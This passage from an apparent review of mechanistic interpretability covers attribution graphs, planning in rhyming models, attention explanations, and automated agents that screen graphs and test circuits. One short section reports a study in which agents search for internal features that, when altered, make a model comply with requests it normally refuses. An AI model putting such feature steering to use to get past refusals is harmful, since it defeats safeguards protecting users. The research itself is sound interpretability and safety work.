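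The researchers also considered a more mundane explanation, that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, so they included prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". This continuation is much less likely to be a stock phrase, and the graphs still contained features for the coming number. The smaller models could work out the number but often got the verb wrong, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

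### The rhyming couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model could have improvised, writing the line word by word and finding a rhyme only at the end, or it could have planned, representing a possible rhyme before starting the line and choosing the other words to lead up to it. The analysts expected it to improvise, with features for the sound and features for the meaning combining at the last word to promote "rabbit".

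The analysts computed a graph with "rabbit" as the target and traced it back. An important part of the circuit was at the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model had written any of the second line. These features received input from features for rhymes with "it", which were active at the end of "grab it", and they fed "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The analysts therefore dropped the improvisation hypothesis.

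This graph did not show whether the early "rabbit" features affected anything except the last word. To find out, the analysts computed another graph with "like" as the target. In it, the same "rabbit" features promoted a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". So the model seemed to have produced "like" partly because it led towards "rabbit".

Interventions supported this account. When the analysts suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended with the corresponding word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, making such changes at any other token had no effect.

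The evidence is convincing for this poem, but the analysts found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The graph would look much the same in both cases. The 70% result doesn't settle the question, because it shows that the model can use a planned word that analysts insert but doesn't measure how often the model produces one itself.

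### Looking for the same mechanism in other models

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to a version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions. It wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." This also rhymes well, but their program found no planning. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

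The program's answer did not explain how Gemma had found the rhyme, so the researchers inspected a circuit of about 26,000 features by hand. They found one group of features for sounds and another for compulsion, which was active on phrases such as "had to grab". Their working hypothesis is that the two groups combined at the end to produce "habit". This is close to what Anthropic's analysts had first expected of Claude.

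Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets in Qwen-3, using 985 first lines. In the larger models, features for the approaching end of a line became active near the end of the second line. These features caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line and copy its rhyming sound. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final rhyme, but the words leading up to it did not seem to suit the new rhyme any better. A small minority of graphs contained features for a specific coming word, such as a "say night" feature active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers conclude that these models seldom plan far ahead.

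In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They took the average activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. This method, which doesn't use transcoders, shifted the rhyme in all the models, though less reliably in the weakest ones.

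To test whether the rest of the second line had changed too, the researchers removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. For example, Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". A reader could guess the last word of the steered line without seeing the first line, and the models often could too. Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning "a universal mechanism".

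The two studies disagree even about Qwen-3, which both tested. The difference may come from how they tested the words before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place and continued to steer the model while it chose the final word. The steering could have produced the new rhyme whatever the preceding words were, which would hide any effect of those words. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so their test is more sensitive, but it does not show how far ahead the preparation began. In the example above, the model chooses "light" largely because of the phrase "in a golden", which it could produce without having chosen "light" at the start of the line. Both results would make sense if these models often prepare for a rhyme a few words ahead but rarely plan a whole line around it.

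In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether other models use information at the line break to choose a rhyme, as Claude did. In the largest Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activity) could predict the coming rhyme word from activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in at most 63% of samples. The others, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, relied on the last word of the first line and hardly responded to changes at the line break.

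The 63% figure is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts, and its 95% confidence interval is 48% to 78%. But Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. The mechanism in the carrot poem therefore looks real but uncommon. A model can rhyme well by using the first line when it generates the final word, and the Llama result suggests that size alone does not make a model use a more elaborate method.

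All four studies automated much of the testing, but people first had to decide what would count as planning and how to detect it:

| Study | What counted as planning | Some of the choices people made |
|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature promotes a later word, and suppressing it early removes that word and changes the next word and at least one in between | How strongly to suppress features; when an output is too garbled to count |
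| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes a later word and also the words that prepare for it | Rules for recognising rhyme features; multiplying old ones by −3 and new ones by 7 |
| Maar and colleagues | Activity at an earlier position affects a later word, and the words in between make it more likely | Ten families of rhymes and 1,050 first lines; steering at 1.5 times the average difference |
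| Ma and Rui | Replacing activity at a position redirects the rhyme; a readable rhyme is only weaker evidence | Which positions to test; which pairs of couplets to swap |

Some of these choices could easily affect the result. For instance, Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a rhyme feature only if at least seven of its ten most active tokens began with the same vowel or ended with the same consonant. They say these rules miss a fair number of rhyme features, which would have kept promoting the old rhyme during the experiment.

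### When the answer is unclear

An analyst also has to decide when a graph or an experiment does not support any explanation. Nainani and colleagues applied their program to 60 programming tasks that Gemma had solved. It classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. The researchers say they spent a significant part of their effort on ambiguous cases. Sometimes the supposedly planned word was already in the prompt, so the model might only have been copying it. In other cases, suppressing a feature removed the word but also turned the output into nonsense, which is weak evidence that the model had planned the word.

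In one of the clearer cases, the model had to write a function that sorts pairs by their second element. This required a comma followed by an instruction containing the number 1. Features for "1" were active before the model wrote the comma, and suppressing them made it close the bracket instead, so the code failed its test.

Their evidence for another task is less convincing. The correct formula for tetrahedral numbers contains a 2, and the earliest feature they counted as planning for the 2 was in the model's first layer, on the word "find" near the start of the prompt. The model had probably not yet processed the words "tetrahedral number", so the feature could hardly have represented a plan for that formula. Suppressing it changed the answer, but a feature can affect an answer without being part of a plan. An analyst would need to check where the feature was as well as whether it met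 the criteria.

Sometimes a graph is correct but does not explain what the analyst wants to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) points out that this is not a useful explanation, because anyone could guess that the model had copied the name. The original method does not show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than some other word. Cases like this are partly why Anthropic's analysts got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts.

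### Explaining attention

Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to include the causes of attention. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which gives every earlier position a score and takes more information from positions with higher scores. The new method divides each score into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σ a(i) × b(j) × m(i, j) + other terms

Here a(i) is the activity of a feature at the position receiving information, b(j) is the activity of a feature at the position being scored, and m(i, j) is the strength of that pairing in the head's weights. The other terms cover constant biases and errors. If a "yellow" feature has an activity of 2, a "banana" feature has an activity of 3, and their pairing has a strength of 0.5, they add 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If a "red" feature also has an activity of 2 but its pairing with "banana" has a strength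 of −0.5, that pair subtracts 3.

The method also calculates how much each head contributed to an edge. For the "Sally" prompt, this led the analysts to a small set of heads that tended to attend to names, especially the names of aunts and uncles. The analysts could then use the graph to explain why the model had copied "Sally".

The analysts compared two nearly identical prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the prompt, but found no clear evidence of this.

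They traced "Yes" in the yellow graph back to features for plausible properties, and "No" in the red graph back to features for statements that do not fit together. Both paths then led back to features on "banana", which did not explain why the answers differed. The difference was in the heads that carried the information. "Yellow" and "banana" together raised the scores of one set of heads, while "red" and "banana" raised the scores of another. The model seemed to check directly whether the two words matched. An analyst who had looked only at the yellow prompt would have had much less reason to notice the heads.

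The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", and again there was no clear evidence that the model had first calculated the sum. Changing the colour features these heads used could reverse the answer about the banana, which supports the proposed mechanism.

Reading these graphs still takes a lot of judgement. A program can rank the heads and the pairs of features, but an analyst has to label both features in a pair and decide which pairs matter. The analyst may also need to explain why the head did not attend elsewhere, because positions compete for its attention. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important negative effects, so an analyst has to look for them.

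The extension also has a technical drawback. Cross-layer transcoders allow edges to skip layers, so the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers an edge crosses. To avoid this, the researchers used a different kind of auxiliary network, which finds features at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, but contributions through the MLP layers no longer simply add up, so these contributions may be harder to interpret or may apply only to the exact prompt.

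Researchers are still building tools for this work. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive display for studying attention heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* argues that researchers lack tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token, and so proposes another way to break attention scores into interpretable parts.

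### Where error nodes end the trail

Explaining attention does not solve the problem of error nodes. In the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, Kamath and colleagues found that certain heads attended to the option that had "correct answer" features. This explained how the model selected option B, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct.

In the graph, features for 1945 appeared to combine with features for the end of the war. The analysts tried to trace how information from the question reached the answer, but had to stop where error nodes obscured the inputs. They could not tell from the graph whether the hidden activity fitted their account or involved another mechanism.

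### What analysts leave out

Lindsey and colleagues describe their published diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". The diagram for the carrot poem leaves out features in the full graph that promoted words containing an "ab" sound, as in "grab". For a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the analysts left a "predict size" group out of the simpler diagrams because it had a weaker effect than the other groups.

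Both omissions are reasonable for explaining the main mechanism, but less so for predicting what the model would do after an intervention, because a weak path can matter more once a stronger one is removed. Lindsey and colleagues published interactive versions of their graphs, so readers can check what was left out.

Lindsey and colleagues also chose their cases selectively. They call them "undoubtedly a biased sample" and offer them as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, not as evidence of how common those mechanisms are. They believe the method revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they did not formally record their predictions in advance or run a blinded comparison.

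The analysts did settle the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which prevented them from rearranging the groups to fit the results. The poem and banana cases also count against the worry that analysts find only what they expect, since in both they moved away from their first hypothesis because of what they saw in the graphs.

### Whether two analysts would agree

None of the case studies described here reports a test in which two analysts read the same graph independently, so it is unclear how much of a published mechanism depends on who read the graph.

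The closest evidence is indirect. Hanna and Ameisen wrote rules to find planning features automatically and report results similar to those of their manual search. This suggests that the features were fairly easy to recognise, but the same researchers wrote the rules and did the manual search. Several groups have also reproduced the Dallas circuit in another model, but they already knew what Anthropic had found.

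A proper test would give several analysts the same unlabeled graph and ask each for a mechanism and a prediction of what particular interventions would do. Comparing their predictions would be more informative than comparing how they grouped the features. One analyst might separate "Texas" from "Texas government" while another combined them, and both could still predict that suppressing those features would stop the model from answering "Austin". If their predictions differed, an experiment could show who was right. The analysts would also need to agree on terms beforehand, because two people could find the same "say night" feature three words before "night" and disagree only about whether to call it a plan.

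## Programs that screen graphs and propose explanations

Once a program has labeled and grouped a graph, another program can read it. Researchers tried this in two ways in 2026. Some used a language model to search many annotated graphs for the few worth an analyst's time. Others built agents, which are language models that can call tools and use the results to choose the next step. These agents answer questions about a graph, or propose explanations and test them. Both approaches produce useful leads, but nobody has measured what the search missed, and an agent that matches published findings may have memorised them.

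### Screening 1,000 graphs

Patel and colleagues started with 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, such as "Some of the best candidates for future deep", which continues with "space". They kept a passage only if Gemma-2-2B's most likely next token matched the article and had a probability of at most 80%. They also excluded passages that continued with a function word such as "the". Only a few percent of the passages remained.

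The rules remove many dull graphs, but they also limit what the search can find. Gemma predicted the next word correctly in all 1,000 passages, so none of the graphs can explain a mistake. Someone checking a model for faults would probably want passages where it predicted the wrong word.

After the program had annotated the graphs, GPT-5.4 rated each one from 1 to 10 on five criteria. The instructions illustrated four of them with mechanisms that earlier researchers had found:

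| Criterion | Example in the instructions |
|---|---|
| A hidden intermediate concept, or several steps of reasoning | "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin" |
| Parallel or competing computations | The rough and exact paths in addition |
| Abstract concepts rather than particular words | Features for meaning that several languages share |
| An unexpected mechanism | Written reasoning that does not reflect how the model got its answer |
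| Other interesting structure | None |

The researchers used the ratings to choose 10 graphs, reviewed those by hand and reported two as interesting. The program probably annotated all 1,000 graphs for around $50, at about five cents each, plus the cost of the ratings. People would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours to do the same work.

One of the two graphs came from the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph contained groups of features for rivers and streams, although the prompt does not mention water. When the researchers let Gemma write more, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the river features show the model planning ahead.

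A simpler possible explanation is that Gemma needed the river features just to produce "Fork", since many American rivers have a North Fork. To show planning as the rhyming studies defined it, someone would have to suppress those features and find that a later word, such as "River", also changed. Patel and colleagues report no such experiment.

The other prompt was "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which Gemma continued with "Animated". The most likely next tokens each named a different award category, and the graph had a group for each, including animation and documentary. The model seemed to promote several answers at once. This is partly to be expected, because the selection rule had excluded every prompt on which Gemma gave one token a probability above 80%, so other tokens always had some support. The graph still shows which features provided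 that support.

### What the search may have missed

Whether two interesting graphs out of ten is a good result depends on how many of the 990 graphs that GPT-5.4 rejected were also interesting. Patel and colleagues report no check of those. If a fifth of them were interesting, the ratings were no better than choosing at random, and the search missed about 200 interesting graphs. If none were, the search found every interesting graph.

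Reading a random sample of the rejected graphs would test whether the ratings helped. Suppose reviewers read 50 of them, mixed in with the 10 selected graphs, without knowing which were which, and found nothing interesting among the 50. That would be fair evidence that the ratings helped, but at the 95% confidence level, there could still be more than 50 interesting graphs among the 990 rejected.

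The criteria probably favour familiar mechanisms, since the examples show GPT-5.4 what an interesting graph looks like. The last two criteria allow for new ones, but GPT-5.4 has to recognise them from the group names. It received the prompt, the output, the groups and a sample of feature labels, but apparently not the edges. Its input therefore showed that a graph had a "Texas" group but not how strongly that group affected the output, although the first criterion requires a concept to have a real effect.

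The search relies on labels, so it could miss even a mechanism that its instructions describe. The annotation program's names for groups in addition graphs, such as "digit tokens", would have given GPT-5.4 almost no sign of the rough and exact paths.

### Asking questions about a graph

Programs that only screen graphs leave the explanation to people. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several agents that answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features. The agents use tool calls to follow edges through the attribution graph over several steps.

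On the Dallas prompt, for example, a user might ask whether the model worked out the state before naming its capital. An agent could start at "Austin", look up the features with the strongest edges into it, find "Texas" features among them, and check whether "Dallas" features fed those. Analysts read graphs similarly. Patel and colleagues' grouping program never uses the edges, so it could not answer this question from the graph.

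A user gives the system a new task by writing what Tan and colleagues call a skill, a set of instructions with suitable tools, such as one that changes a feature's activity. The agents need no extra training, but whoever writes the skill has to decide what the agents should look for, so some of the analyst's judgement goes into the instructions.

Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks related to safety:

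- **Spurious features.** A probe may rely on a coincidence in its training data. A probe for positive film reviews might respond to the names of popular actors, for instance. The agents have to detect this kind of error.
- **Hidden knowledge.** Researchers train a model to keep a word secret, as in the game Taboo, and the agents try to discover it.
- **Jailbreaking.** The agents look for features whose activity they can change to make the model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

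On all three tasks, the system did about as well as or better than methods designed for that task that do not use attribution graphs. The comparison helps show whether the graphs are worth the work of computing them, since a simpler method that did better would make them pointless. It does not show how the agents compare with an analyst who has the same graph.

An agent can also succeed at these tasks without explaining the model correctly. It might find a secret word because one feature for that word is strongly active, without working out how the model avoids saying it. A jailbreak can work for reasons the agent never identified. The advantage of such tasks is that people can check the answer, because whoever trained the model knows the secret word.

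### Competing explanations of a feature

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, apply the same idea to single features. Their agent keeps several possible explanations and looks for evidence against each, whereas most labeling programs read a few sample texts and write one label.

For every explanation, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them through the model. It scores the explanation on seven measures, including how well a language model can use the explanation to pick out texts that activate the feature, and how much the feature's activity differs between the two sets. The agent then corrects the explanation's weakest points. If two quite different explanations do about equally well, the agent reports both and marks the feature as having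 several meanings.

This worked well for a feature whose original label was about knowledge and understanding in discussions of technology but omitted that the sample texts were in informal French. All four revisions mentioned French. Texts written to fit the best revision activated the feature much more than their controls did, while texts written to fit the original label activated it no more than theirs.

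The overall results are less convincing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each original label with up to four revisions and counted how often a revision ranked first. This happened for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They describe this as a consistent improvement, but with four revisions, one would rank first 80% of the time even if all five explanations were equally good.

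The results for one layer of the model show how often each version won:

| Model writing the explanations | Features | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
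| If all were equally good | | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With Claude, revisions won for 50 of the 60 features, only two more than the 48 (80%) expected if all the labels were equally good. Gemini's results are also close to what equally good labels would produce. With GPT-4o mini, the original label did better than any single revision. The 80% figure would be somewhat lower if the agent often stopped before its fourth revision, but the count still can't show that revising helped. Comparing the original label with only the final revision would be a fairer test.

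The ranking method averages an explanation's ranks on the seven measures, so it can also hide a serious failure. In the French example, one revision ranked above the original label even though the revision's texts activated the feature less than their controls did.

With GPT-4o mini, the process costs about $0.006 and takes three minutes per feature, compared with seven seconds for a single label. Explaining a graph of 585 features one at a time would cost less than $4 but take about 29 hours, so an analyst might reasonably reserve the agent for the features that matter most to a proposed mechanism.

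A companion agent looks for features to explain. It picks out those that respond much more to one group of prompts than to the others. In a small model trained on Python code, it found two of the four neurons that earlier researchers had linked by hand to closing quotation marks. According to Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, the manual analysis took one researcher about a day, while the agent took less than two minutes.

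That comparison favours the program, because the earlier researchers had analysed a whole circuit, while the program only looked for neurons that could tell groups of prompts apart. The groups included strings in single quotes and strings in double quotes, so the program already had the distinction it needed. One of the neurons it missed responds to both types of quotation mark, so that neuron could not separate the groups.

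### Comparing agents with published findings

To explain a circuit, an agent must identify what each component does and how the components work together. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to do this and compared its explanations with those in published studies of six circuits.

The agent uses Claude Opus 4.1 and starts with a circuit that people have already located. It studies one attention head or MLP layer at a time. In each round, it reviews the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses and chooses new experiments. It makes about 14 tool calls per component on average. Sometimes it writes new prompts to test a hypothesis. For example, when a head seemed to track who gives something to whom, the agent replaced the people with a company and a client to see whether the head still behaved the same way. Claude then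 groups the components by role, and GPT-5 judges which published description each explanation fits best.

The agent's explanations often agreed with the experts' but seldom matched them completely. When Haklay and colleagues gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for explanations in a single pass, it did about as well as the agent. The extra experiments may have added little, or the comparison may not have detected what they added. The researchers also found two reasons to distrust the comparison.

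One problem is that the language model may have memorised the published answer. The best-known of the six circuits is in GPT-2 Small and completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any data, it listed individual attention heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the findings.

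This would have been easy to miss. During the analysis, Claude never said it recognised the task, and it usually described the heads in different words from the original paper. Its explanations also contained mistakes, which might have suggested it was working from the data alone. For another circuit, Claude could guess a similar mechanism from the task, though it did not recite the findings.

To find out how much Claude relied on the data, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled values. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then fell substantially. Claude must therefore have used the data, since memorised answers would not have become worse. While accuracy held steady, Claude may have recovered the pattern despite the noise or filled the gaps from memory, so the test doesn't show how much memorisation contributed.

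The published answer may also be incomplete. An earlier study of Pythia-160M, another small model, described head 2.6 as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. People could reasonably disagree about whether 42% is enough to justify the name. But if the published name counts as the right answer, an agent that describes the head more accurately will score lower.

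One proposed alternative is to test whether the heads in a group are interchangeable by swapping the weights of two heads and measuring how much the model's output changes. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small. A silhouette score then shows whether heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them.

On the five circuits tested this way, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random but below the experts' on every circuit. Its results varied a lot between runs, and its best run beat the experts on three of the five circuits.

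This test avoids the problems of memorisation and incomplete answers because it does not use published descriptions. But it evaluates only the grouping, so an agent could group the right heads and still describe their function wrongly.

### Circuits with known answers

Testing agents on circuits that people designed also avoids both problems. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. One transformer calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. The study left out two models for the Mary and John task because an agent might have memorised the answer.

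Their agent, HyVE, examines one component at a time. It collects observations, proposes a role, and writes and runs code to test it. If the test contradicts the proposal, the agent tries another. At the end, it gives each component one of five general tags, describes its role in words, and says what the whole circuit does. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
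|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the circuit's task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The agents look better when judged by their tags than by their descriptions. Of the 163 components, 72 are tagged "mapper", so an agent that always answered "mapper" would be right 44% of the time. The best average score for descriptions was only 0.59, where 0.5 means partially correct. This measure is strict, though, because two language models judged each description and the lower score counted.

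Gemini correctly described the task of 83% of the circuits, even though its descriptions of the components were often incomplete or wrong. It had examples of each circuit's inputs and outputs, and a capable model could often guess the task from these. An agent can therefore identify a circuit's task without understanding how the circuit performs it, so checking only the final answer doesn't show whether the agent understood the circuit.

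The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. They tended to make mistakes later, by planning incomplete tests, writing code that failed, or never settling on a hypothesis. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code runs ended in an error.

These circuits are also much simpler than an attribution graph. They have about two components on average and ten at most, and HyVE receives the list of components at the start. In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues gave it ten components of a Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. These results are encouraging, but other researchers had published the circuit in 2025, so memorisation could again have helped.

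### Whether full automation would be enough

In January 2025, the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* argued that fully automating the pipelines of the time would not produce satisfactory explanations. Later systems have only partly solved this problem.

Programs that label, group and screen graphs make existing methods faster without adding evidence. If an error node hides a step, a better label for the next feature will not reveal it. If the model reached its answer through attention, standard attribution graphs will leave out the reason, no matter how many a program processes. Kamath and colleagues made progress on attention by changing the method.

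Agents can do more because they can collect evidence missing from the original graph. In principle, an agent could compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, as Anthropic's analysts did, and find the inactive "can't answer" features that a single graph omits. Haklay and colleagues' agent already designs similar comparisons, but its explanations scored no better than those Claude wrote in a single pass.

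HyVE's results suggest that better methods alone would not be enough either. Khan and colleagues gave it small, complete circuits with known roles, and the best agents still described many components wrongly or incompletely.

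## Testing a proposed mechanism by intervention

Because an attribution graph describes the replacement model, researchers test a proposed mechanism by intervening on the original model. Programs can now run thousands of these tests, but people still decide what each test would show. The published success rates depend heavily on those decisions.

### Suppressing and swapping groups in the Dallas circuit

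After fixing the labels and groups for the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group in Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features reduced the activity of the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. Suppressing the "capital" features reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which the two paths run separately and meet near the output. The model's answers also fit, since it named other states' capitals without the "Dallas" features and something other than a capital without the "say a capital" features.

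The analysts then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features they had found with the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the suppression results, because almost any serious damage to the model could remove "Austin" but would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento". It also shows that the path through the state can outweigh the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin", though not how much each path contributes when nobody intervenes.

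Some other swaps worked only when the analysts activated the new features more strongly. These features did not represent a U.S. state, and the analysts suggest that they fit less naturally into the circuit.

### Constrained patching

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers, so researchers must choose the layers in which to change its effect. Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching, as did Lindsey's team. In this method, researchers choose a range of layers and change what the feature writes to each one. They keep the rest of each MLP layer's output in that range as it was in the normal run. They let the model recompute its MLP layers only after that range and hold the attention patterns fixed throughout.

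This prevents the program from counting an effect twice, but it also guarantees some agreement with the graph. Suppose a "Dallas" feature contributes 2 to the input of a "Texas" feature, and both are within the range. If researchers reverse the "Dallas" feature, its contribution becomes −2, and the input to "Texas" falls by exactly 4. Nothing else in the range can respond, so the result adds nothing to what the edge in the graph already implied.

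Effects beyond the range can contradict the graph. The graph may have missed another mechanism that overwhelms the predicted effect, or a chain of several steps may exist only in the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. Outputs are also easier to interpret than feature activity.

The choice of range also matters. If the range includes the features that should respond, it prevents them from responding and may hide a real effect. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a group can affect the output, but it makes the group's effect look larger than a range chosen in advance would. They call their validation "very coarse", partly for this reason and partly because they changed whole groups at once and mainly checked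 whether effects went in the right direction.

They also tested the replacement model more generally by making the same change in it and in the original model. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over later layers. A graph that predicts a feature's effects well in nearby layers can therefore predict them poorly many layers later.

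### Suppressing the groups ADAG found

Arora and colleagues tested the groups that ADAG had found for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They set the activity of one group at a time to zero and recorded the most likely next tokens:

| Group suppressed | Probability of "Austin" | Most likely other token |
|---|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | 0.2% or less | "Texas", 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | "Oklahoma", 22.1% |
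| "capital city initiation" | 87.9% | "Texas", 9.3% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% | "Texas", 1.2% |
| Each of the other 21 groups | 94.1% to 96.9% | At most 2.8% |

Without any intervention, the probability of "Austin" was 96.5%. The large effects fit the labels well. Without the group that promotes capital cities, the model output the state instead, and without the "Dallas Texas" group, its output shifted towards "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta". The increase for "not[southern capitals]" was in the predicted direction but small.

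The same kind of group had much less effect on a question with the answer "Sacramento". Suppressing "Los Angeles California" lowered the probability of "Sacramento" only to 89.1%, compared with 93% to 95% when most of the other groups were suppressed. Perhaps neurons outside the group also represented California. The Dallas results alone would have given a misleading idea of how important such a group usually is.

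A third question, about Georgia, provides a better test of a label. Llama ranked "Georgia" above "Atlanta" under 19 of the 20 reported suppressions. The exception was suppressing the group labeled "state name bias", which made "Atlanta" the most likely token, at 43.6%. Someone who had read only the label would have predicted this result.

No one had to choose or interpret the groups one at a time for these experiments, but the paper reports no comparison with random groups. The 21 groups with little effect on the Dallas question are a partial control, since they show that suppressing a group does not always make the model break down. However, they may differ from the effective groups in size or influence, so they do not show that the effective groups mattered because of the concepts in their labels. Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to harmful medical advice and found groups whose activity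 strongly affected how often Llama gave it.

### Swapping answers automatically

Birardi and Paulo designed their test of probe prompting to include such comparisons. It automates the swap from Texas to California and repeats it for many pairs of prompts, with a source, whose answer the model would normally give, and a target, whose answer it should give instead. The researchers used four sets of prompts for Gemma-2-2B:

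| Domain | Question | Intermediate step | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | The capital of the state containing a city | State | 2,450 |
| Books | The author of the book in which a character appears | Book | 90 |
| Products | The founder of the company that makes a product | Company | 132 |
| Paintings | The first name of a painting's painter | Painter | 90 |

For each pair, the program takes the source's groups from one graph and the target's groups from another. It adds −2 times each source feature's normal contribution, which more than cancels it, and 20 times each target feature's normal contribution. The attention patterns can change, unlike in constrained patching. The program then checks whether the target's answer appears in the next few tokens.

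In one successful swap, the source was Holden Caulfield and the target was Katniss Everdeen. The program suppressed 11 features and amplified 63. The model then gave "Suzanne", the first name of the author of *The Hunger Games*, a probability of about 95%, and went on to name the right book.

Each question has three kinds of group: those for the input (such as the city), the intermediate step (the state) and the answer (the capital). The program tries all seven combinations. If a swap fails at the standard strength of 20, the program tries strengths from 0.1 upwards and stops at the first success. If none succeeds, it finds the interval in which the model's predictions change most sharply and tries six more strengths within it.

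This search is useful because a strength of 20 is often too strong. When the researchers tried to redirect Ohio's answer to Oklahoma's at that strength, the model began with a meaningless piece of computer code. The swap succeeded at a strength of 5. Strengths of 50, 100 and 200 turned none of 80 near misses into successes.

### Success rates and controls

The researchers compared the groups with two controls. For the random control, the program picks features that belong to none of the relevant groups, matching the number of features and their distribution over layers. It does this three times for each pair and keeps the best result. For the influence control, it picks the features with the highest node influence until their total matches that of the labeled features. Both controls use the same search over strengths as the groups, but neither uses the seven combinations.

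| Domain | All three kinds of group | Best combination for each pair | Random control | Influence control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 43.1% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 15.6% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 25.8% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 11.1% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

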